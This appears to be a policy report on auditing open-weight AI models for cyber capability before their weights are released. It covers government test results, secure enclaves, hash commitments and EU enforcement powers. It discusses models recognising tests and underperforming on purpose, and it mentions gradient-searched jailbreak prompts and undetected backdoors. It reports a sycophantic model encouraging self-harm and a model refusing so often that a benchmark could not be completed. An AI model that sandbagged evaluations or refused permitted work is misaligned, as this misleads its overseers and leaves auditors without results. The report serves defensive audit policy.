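AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released. It gave them 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and 8 experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then found the closed model with the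 most similar score to each and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The models also attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months old and not among the leaders in cyber ability.

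AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it lacks persistence over a long job, not because it lacks hacking skill. The narrow tasks include only eight at expert level, so each one changes the expert score by 12.5 percentage points. But the matches between open and closed models stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so the result does not depend on a tight token budget.

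The practical gap may be smaller, given the prices of the models. At advertised rates, a full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker with $85 could have run DeepSeek V4 Pro 71 times. An auditor worried about attackers with little money should also compare models at equal cost.

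The gap is also a poor basis for forecasts. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will match those jumps within 4 to 7 months.

### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall (CAISI, 2026). That gap is larger than the roughly two months implied by DeepSeek's own benchmark results and the five months AISI found on its narrow cyber tasks.

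CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and combined them with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

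This works well for tracking general progress, but it assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, and an auditor looking for a particular danger can't rely on that. In an evaluation from late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, on two cyber benchmarks. It scored 50.5 per cent on one, well above the 36.7 per cent of the earlier DeepSeek V3.1, but both models scored exactly 40 per cent on the other. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement. That is a fair summary of the average, but it would not reassure someone worried about the skill that the first benchmark measures.

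DeepSeek V4 Pro may be the best example here of a near-threshold model. If its pre-training used about 20 trillion tokens, its compute was probably below the European threshold, and a model in the law's lower tier was five to eight months behind the world's most capable models. Leaving such models unexamined is safe only if the leading models of five to eight months earlier weren't dangerous.

The British and American results for GLM-5.2 agree closely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, though it found GLM-5.2's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Agreement between two government laboratories that used partly different tasks is stronger evidence than either result alone.

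Tests of refusals are less consistent. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, when the request stated no criminal purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused nothing in 2026 tests by SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. The wording of the requests may explain why GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's requests and none of SaferAI's. Refusals like Claude's also make it hard to compare models fairly, since an auditor can't measure the ability of a closed model that won't attempt the tasks. AISI and CAISI avoided this problem in their joint test of Kimi K3 by running the closed American models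 with their outer safeguards switched off.

### Tests before and after publication

Most of these tests came too late to affect the release of the weights.

| Model | Tester | Weights public | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Wallace and colleagues | August 2025 | August 2025, from tests before release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
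| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | June and April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI (2026) | due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |

SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 after its release, but the Kimi K3 assessment shows that outside testers can get results before a model's weights are due to be published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July.

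The speed made the evaluation less complete. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based K3's overall cyber rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was more uncertain than the ratings of other models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI instead downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and confirmed its installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's scores.

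Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. On 14 August it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave outside security partners a chance to find problems before release, but Z.ai chose the partners and decided how long they had.

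### What an audit can miss

AISI says its results probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it didn't try to optimise its set-up for them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals. Of the studies in the table, only OpenAI's reports results for a model that the testers had trained further, so the others measured roughly what an ordinary user gets on the day of release.

Small changes in set-up can shift scores by several points. GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. Tools can matter more. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges in a test by the security company Graphistry, while Claude Opus working inside Graphistry's own software solved 35. Semgrep, another security company, tested how well models find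 a common type of access flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61 per cent. Both the model and the tools differed in these comparisons, so the effect of the tools alone is unclear. But an auditor who uses only a basic set-up should allow for better tools raising scores by more than a few points.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which it could do if a simulated network has no staff or ordinary traffic. A model that associated high scores with restrictions could perform badly on purpose, and someone who sees only its answers can't distinguish this from inability. An auditor who has the weights can train a copy briefly on similar tasks, and a sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability. Before Kimi K3's weights were public, outside auditors could do this only if Moonshot provided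 a way. Neither AISI nor CAISI reports checking for this problem, so its effect on the results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is unknown.

Contaminated benchmarks usually cause the opposite error. If a model saw the test questions or their answers during training, its score exaggerates its ability. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 78. The gap grew from 7 points to 34, which is a good reason to distrust the public result, although PortBench may simply be harder or test different skills. Contamination can also hide a danger, because if an older open model had memorised the answers to a cyber benchmark, a much more skilled new model might appear to add no new capability.

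Training after the audit is probably the biggest source of error. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and the new model was much better at cyber tasks. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that uses real software vulnerabilities. Any company could download the same GLM-5.2 weights that Z.ai started from. An auditor who examined GLM-5.2 in June would have had to predict what further training could enable it to do two months later.

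Few users have Z.ai's staff, data and knowledge of the model, so the improvement Z.ai achieved is close to an upper limit on what most of them could achieve in that time. By contrast, extra cyber training barely improved OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agentic work before release, which may have left less room for improvement. An auditor therefore can't assume that the margin to allow for further training is the same for different models.

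### When a small advantage justifies a delay

Kimi K3 is a useful case because it was only somewhat better than the best open-weight model before it. Suppose that on 23 July a regulator could make Moonshot withhold the weights, and had to base its decision only on the joint British and American results.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is running code of the model's choice on the target, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 never did so in 41 attempts, so its true success rate on similar flaws is probably below 7 per cent.

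This result alone would not justify a delay. Tools can make a difference at least as large as this 8-point advantage, so a skilled user of GLM-5.2 might already have closed the gap. The score for GLM-5.2 is also uncertain, because CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. The stated error was only 0.9 points, so the testers' set-up probably changed.

K3's results on the simulated network are more concerning. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, someone making 22 attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

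The simulation is easier than most real targets because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real company, alarms would quickly expose anyone who made 22 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access, but many organisations have networks like that.

These results seem to justify a delay of two to four weeks, provided that someone uses the time. Forty more runs would narrow the uncertainty considerably. If K3 succeeded in 5 of 50 runs overall, its true success rate would probably lie between 3 and 22 per cent. The auditors could also give a copy of K3 further training and test it, which they couldn't do properly through the hosted service, and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Attackers could still have used K3 through Moonshot's service during the delay,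 and its safeguards did not stop the institutes' own simulated attacks. But Moonshot could have watched for misuse and closed accounts.

A longer delay would have achieved little if GLM-5.3 was at least as good at hacking as K3, because Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was due to end in late August and anyone could then have downloaded it instead. The regulator would have had no good reason to wait at all if GLM-5.2 had already completed the network attack in one run out of ten, since K3's better average would then only have made attacks more convenient.

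Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each model is judged only against the best one already available, a series of releases can raise the danger to a high level without any single large step. GLM-5.2 was 52 points behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. Seven steps of 8 points, each too small to justify a delay, would close that gap. The regulator therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a certain rate of success at running code on a target, above which a model requires a full review no matter what else people can download.

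Developers already use relative comparisons to classify their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For biology, its developers compared it with 12 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They gave each model three attempts and the same output limit, which makes the comparison fairer than many. But three of the 12 models graded some of the written answers, and models may give higher grades to answers in their own style. The standard for "Limited" also becomes easier to meet as each new model joins the list.

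### Audits that continue after release

Supporters of open weights can reply that no single audit has to find everything, because publishing the weights lets anyone keep looking. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, for example, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep, and evaluations by CAISI, AISI and SaferAI followed. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own servers, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did best on narrow technical tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* later found that K3 was considerably more reliable over long attacks, but had no verified successes in open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

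This is more scrutiny than most closed models get from people the developer did not choose. The published weights also stay the same, so a laboratory can repeat another's test exactly, or repeat its own a year later with better tools. These repeat tests could correct an audit that underestimated the model, and they give the next audit an up-to-date comparison. In the EU, a bad result could also support a Commission decision to designate a near-threshold model as a systemic-risk model.

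None of this can undo the release. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, made it excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

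Continuing audits are also incomplete, because outsiders can test only the versions they can find. Casper and colleagues note that people often modify and redistribute open-weight models many times, sometimes across several countries, and that researchers struggle to track where the models go. Repeating a test on the original weights does not show what a private copy can do after someone has trained it for attacks.

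## Giving auditors access while the weights are still secret

An audit can change the decision to release an open-weight model only while the weights are still secret, when the developer decides how much access outside testers get. For example, the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 before its release had to use Moonshot's hosted service.

Developers usually keep the training data, the number of training tokens, the training methods, the checkpoints and the computing cluster's records secret even after they release the weights. Compute verification needs this information, so a compute auditor still depends on the developer's cooperation after release, while a capability auditor no longer does.

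### The case against testing through an interface

Most outside testers get black-box access, meaning they send the model prompts and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of testing finds too little. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts, so harmless answers can't show that a dangerous ability or a backdoor is absent. Testers also can't examine the parts of the system separately. If a model gives no answer to a question about growing a pathogen, they may not know whether a filter blocked the answer, the model refused, or the model didn't know the answer.

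White-box access means full access to a model's weights and internal calculations. It lets testers calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use the results to search for a prompt that produces one. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, used prompts that researchers had developed this way on open models. Testers can also look for signs of particular knowledge inside the network, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

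Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the developer's code, training settings and internal test results as well. Finding settings that work for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, so an auditor who starts from nothing may spend the whole audit looking for them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. That argument is good for a hosted chatbot, whose users have the same interface as the auditor, but weak for open weights, because attackers will have white-box access from the day of release.

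Casper and colleagues propose safeguards that keep the weights on the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) agrees that auditors need deeper access but objects that this arrangement exposes their tests to the developer. The developer could then train its next model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and sharing questions about weapons may itself be dangerous.

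In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access for auditors. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, and they consider it suitable for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk. The highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and its uses include auditing models whose deployment depends on the results. Publishing weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to use the highest level when an audit is meant to inform the decision to publish, even for a near-threshold model whose size might suggest the lowest.

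Time matters as much as depth of access. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A 20-business-day evaluation starting at Kimi K3's launch on 16 July would have ended on 12 August, 16 days after the planned release of the weights.

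### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor cannot establish | Risk of a leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | how the hosted model answers | what it can do without safeguards or after further training | very low for the weights, but the developer can see the tests | low |
| Queries with safeguards off | what the model can do without filters or refusals | what further training would add | low for the weights, but testers could misuse the model | low, plus the developer's time |
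| Testing on the developer's premises | nearly everything, including the effects of further training | whether the developer has withheld files or records | low to moderate, since no copy has to leave | travel, secure rooms and staff |
| A copy held by the regulator | everything the weights can show, using private tests | how the developer trained the model | highest, because thieves have a second place to attack | chips and strong security |
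| A secure enclave | the results of programs both sides have approved | anything that needs unplanned exploration | low if the hardware is secure | little extra computing, but a lot of legal work and code review |

For the second form, the developer can switch off its filters or supply a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a dishonest tester could use such a version to plan a cyberattack. For an open-weight model this adds little lasting risk, because users can remove the refusals themselves once they have the weights.

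Interfaces can also leak details of the model. Testers who see the probability of each possible next token can sometimes work out the model's size and architecture. This matters for a closed model but hardly for an open one, because its configuration file will soon be public. Casper and colleagues add that even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, a tester may be able to reconstruct them when an interface returns certain combinations of weights and internal signals.

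Testing on the developer's premises allows fuller access, and inspectors already work this way in other industries. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The size of the files helps prevent theft. If the auditors' room has an outgoing connection limited to one megabit a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, but sending a report would take seconds. Auditors could still remember what they learned and take it to a competitor. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of this, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

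A regulator with its own copy of the model could test it for as long as it liked without the developer watching. The chips would not be a serious obstacle. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s. At $2.50 an hour each, renting 32 H100s for four weeks would cost about $54,000. Security would probably cost much more, and regulators have little experience of holding secret weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unprotected copy of a frontier model to keep its benchmark private.

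### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The developer and the auditor can both put secrets into an enclave and receive only an agreed result. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party rents a computer and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
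2. The chip fingerprints each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a key that depends on secrets built in at the factory.
3. Each party compares the signed fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The auditor uploads the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
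6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

If the hardware and software have no security flaws, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to see what is inside. Reviewing the code is harder, because a developer's code can also contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

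### What the enclave trials achieved

The first practical test, in 2024, used public material in place of secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the UK's AI institute supplied five rows of a biology data set. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that Anthropic could see the evaluation code.

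Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. At that speed, a million tokens would take more than six days. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that matches its price for ordinary processors without an enclave.

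Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to four bits per parameter. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on the MMLU exam, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. An auditor with this setup would therefore test a somewhat weaker model than the one users will download. They expect that an enclave on a suitable graphics chip could reduce the overhead to about five times.

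Trask, Messing and colleagues used such a chip in 2026 for the first trial in which both sides had real secrets. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on unused prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software connected the two sides, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

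Nvidia puts the overhead at less than 5 per cent, but Trask and colleagues do not report measuring it in the trial. The trial also relied on more trust than the design requires. AVERI accepted that nobody could inspect or restrict all of Google's code. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the enclave's signature. An open-weight developer that rented chips from an unrelated cloud company would avoid this last problem.

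Scale is a bigger problem, because Kimi K3 would need at least 18 chips, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of many machines to future work. The earlier pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal secrets about the model. A cyber audit would also need to run its simulated network inside the protected environment, and auditors would have to approve a new program each time they changed their approach.

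Testing a model in an enclave doesn't establish whether it can do more than its test results show. Petrie and colleagues, who want AI chips to support private evaluations, say that detecting models that developers have trained to underperform on tests is a very difficult open problem. Auditors could look for hidden abilities by training the model further inside the enclave, if the developer allowed it.

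### Test results with a mathematical proof

Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow for verifying the training of a large model, but they are more practical for verifying test results. The developer would run the test on its own computers and keep the weights secret, and the auditor would not have to trust a chipmaker.

Even these proofs take time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. At the speed that Liang and colleagues report for their largest model, a test with 1,000 short questions would take about 36 hours. They estimated that speed by adding up timings of separate operations instead of timing complete runs, so real audits could be slower.

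*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much lighter method, in which the developer fingerprints the model's intermediate results and reveals a few of them, along with the weights needed to recalculate them. Fingerprinting took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. Each check covers only part of the calculation and exposes some weights. That exposure could bother the developer of a closed model but should matter much less to a company that will publish all its weights within weeks.

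An auditor also needs to know what further training would do to the model. In principle, the developer could do the training and prove that it followed the auditor's instructions. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that such a proof took 249 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 554 seconds to prepare the commitments it relies on. If proving each training step took the full 803 seconds, proving 1,000 steps would take about nine days.

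These proofs protect the developer's secrets better than the auditor's. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits assume that the developer can see the whole test. An auditor whose questions are hazardous or meant to be reused would still need an enclave or a copy of the weights.

### Matching the tested file to the released file

An audit before release is of little use if the developer then publishes a different model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation. A cryptographic commitment lets the public check for such a change.

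Suppose a developer has finished training a trillion-parameter model whose weights, w, take up a terabyte. It calculates

h = H(w)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 256 bits. At one gigabyte a second, this takes about 17 minutes. The developer gives h to the regulator, which publishes it with the date. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of the files it is about to test, confirms that it is h, and includes h in its signed report. When the developer releases the weights a month later, anyone can download them and repeat the calculation. Changing even one parameter would produce a different fingerprint.

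A dishonest developer could try to prepare two models with the same fingerprint, a harmless one for the auditor and a dangerous one for release. With SHA-256, the best general method needs about 2^128 attempts, or 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion attempts a second, this would take about ten trillion years.

A match proves that the auditor tested the exact file the public received, and that the file existed when the developer made the commitment. It doesn't prove that the tests were good, that the developer used less than 10^25 FLOP, or that it has no stronger unreleased version. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and a fingerprint of the older model would have given the public no information about the newer one.

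Harmless changes also alter the fingerprint. If a developer has a 16-bit version audited and then publishes a 4-bit one, the fingerprints will differ even though the two versions behave almost alike. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed versions. Developers should also commit to the configuration file and the tokenizer, since changing either can alter the model's behavior.

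An auditor who tests a model only through an interface can't calculate a fingerprint of its files, so the developer could commit to one model and connect the interface to another. With an open-weight model, outsiders may be able to check for this after release. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that models on Nvidia chips usually produce identical results, down to the last bit, when rerun with the same weights, type of chip, software and number of simultaneous requests, though a few compressed models did not. If a developer recorded these details during the audit, anyone could later run the published weights on the same prompts under the same conditions and compare the results.

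Commitments also work for training records, but a token count is easy to guess from its fingerprint because a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible number. The developer therefore combines the record m with a long random number r, commits to H(r, m), and reveals r and m if the regulator later asks for the record. This prevents the developer from rewriting its logs after a dispute begins, though the logs could have been false from the start.

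### Article 78 and the danger of an archive

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer would not have to give its weights to 27 national regulators.

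These duties restrict what officials may do with the weights, but they can't undo a theft. A regulator that kept copies from many companies would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, who could steal them all in one break-in. For closed models, this is a strong objection to a permanent archive.

The security objection to giving a regulator copies of the weights is weaker for open-weight models. A regulator that audits 20 of them a year, keeps each copy for six weeks and deletes it on release would hold two or three secret models at any time. The most dangerous copies would be of models the developer decided not to publish because of the audit, and the regulator should delete these first. The regulator needs only the 32-byte fingerprint to identify a model later, and the developer can keep the weights in case anyone needs to repeat a test.

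### Secrecy when the developer plans to publish

A developer that plans to publish its weights can't claim they are a lasting trade secret, but an early leak would still cost it money. Moonshot planned to be the only company offering Kimi K3 for 11 days, and a leak on the first day would have let competitors host the model immediately. A leak from an audit before launch could have cost it several weeks of sales.

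The public also has an interest in preventing leaks, but the risk of one doesn't make an audit a bad idea. Suppose one near-threshold model in ten has a fault serious enough to justify withholding it, auditors find every such fault, and one audit in a hundred leaks the weights. Audits would then cut the share of these models that reach the public with a serious fault from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If auditors found only half of the faults, the share would still fall to about 5 per cent. The same leak rate is far more worrying for a closed model, whose weights would otherwise have stayed private.

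Some files deserve protection because the developer never meant to publish them. These include helpful-only versions, intermediate checkpoints and teacher models, such as the nine that Moonshot trained for K3. An auditor can often do without them, for instance by removing refusals from the final model instead of asking for a helpful-only version.

Secrecy is a more serious objection to compute verification. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed disclosure of training data could let competitors copy a developer's methods for selecting it. Repeating even 1 per cent of the training of a model trained on 21 trillion tokens would require giving inspectors about 210 billion tokens of data, enough to show which sources the developer used and in what proportions. The developer could reasonably insist that inspectors work at its premises, with temporary accounts and a log of every file they open.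 An enclave that revealed only whether the repeated training matched the original would be better still, once enclaves can run on large clusters.

But a regulator can begin with the number of training steps, the batch size and the length of each passage, which reveal much less. LLM-jp-4's developers published these figures, so other providers could probably give them to a regulator in confidence.

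## Whether regulators can make developers submit to checks

A developer can refuse a check even if it would keep the developer's secrets safe. To get the developer to agree, a government must be able to fine it, block the model's release, or restrict its access to something it wants, such as chips, hosting or paying customers. The European Commission has broad formal powers over general-purpose models, but many of the open-weight models near its threshold come from Chinese companies, which answer first to the Chinese government.

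### The European Commission's powers in practice

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent binding requests for information later that month. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it can fine a provider that ignores such a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses to let the AI Office evaluate its model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. That is a serious amount for a small laboratory, since it is more than twice the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP, which an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues puts at about $7 million.

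The AI Office must request information before it can evaluate a model for compliance, so the August requests could lead to tests. Until then, the Commission has only the providers' own answers.

Requests may also be too slow for open-weight releases. If the Commission had written to Moonshot on the day Kimi K3 launched and allowed two weeks for a reply, the weights would have been public before the deadline.

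Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the power is most useful before release, but that is also when a provider can best argue that the Act does not yet apply.

The AI Office also needs enough people to carry out the checks. If a full evaluation takes 60 working days of a specialist's time, evaluating 20 near-threshold models a year would occupy between five and six specialists full-time. Compute verification would need other staff who can read the logs of a large cluster. The Office can appoint independent experts for evaluations, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work.

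### Leverage over a developer that gives its model away

Foreign manufacturers usually accept EU product rules because they would otherwise lose European sales. The EU has less leverage over a company that gives its model away. If the company earns nothing in Europe, it loses no revenue by ignoring the Commission, and Europeans can still download its model from a site elsewhere. The Commission could fine the company but would have trouble collecting if it had no assets in the EU.

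Such a company may not have to break the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can clearly exclude the EU market from its model's distribution and use. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. The Commission could fine the new provider, but that provider would not have the training logs, checkpoints or token count.

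But most leading open-weight developers earn some money from their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open release after DeepSeek released R1, because it realised that this could make it famous while it still earned money from hosted access and partnerships (quoted in Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Zhipu also sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

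Regulators' leverage depends on how much of that income is at risk. Suppose an audit costs a developer €1 million, including the delay to its release. A developer that earns €40 million a year from European customers would almost certainly accept the audit. One that earns €200,000 would save money by leaving the market, and its weights would remain available.

Regulators can also put pressure on the companies that distribute or run a model. Few people have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most will use it through a hosting company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends open models and opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, but it argues that policymakers should recognise that the firms providing access to models are often well placed.

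| Who has the model | What a regulator could ask for | What the regulator could not control |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | an audit as a condition of selling to European customers | free downloads |
| A site for sharing models | proof of an audit before it lists the files | mirrors and sites in other countries |
| A cloud company offering the model | the same proof, plus monitoring for misuse | customers who upload their own copy |
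| A business that builds on the model | purchase only of audited models | businesses outside the jurisdiction |
| A private user | very little | nearly everything |

A law that made these companies responsible could give developers a reason to accept an audit before release. For example, a model-sharing site could refuse to list a large model unless the fingerprint in a signed audit report matched the uploaded files. A developer that skipped the audit could still publish its model elsewhere, but it would lose many of the users and much of the publicity that attracted it to open release.

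This arrangement would reduce casual use more than determined misuse, because an attacker can find a mirror and rent chips to run the model. It would also be hard to apply to modified models. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite, and no one could audit them all. A site would need a rule for which derivatives require a new report, but it is hard to tell from a derivative's weights how much extra training it received.

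The American debate about hosts has mostly been about where models come from. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes calls to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Such measures could hurt Chinese developers commercially but would not make them more likely to accept an audit, because they would face sanctions either way. Hosts can help enforce audits only if they can restore access to a model once it passes.

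### The American exemption

The federal government has a voluntary review of frontier models, but in August 2026 it reportedly exempted open-weight models made in the United States. If so, it stopped asking developers to submit the models for which a test before release matters most, though they could still volunteer.

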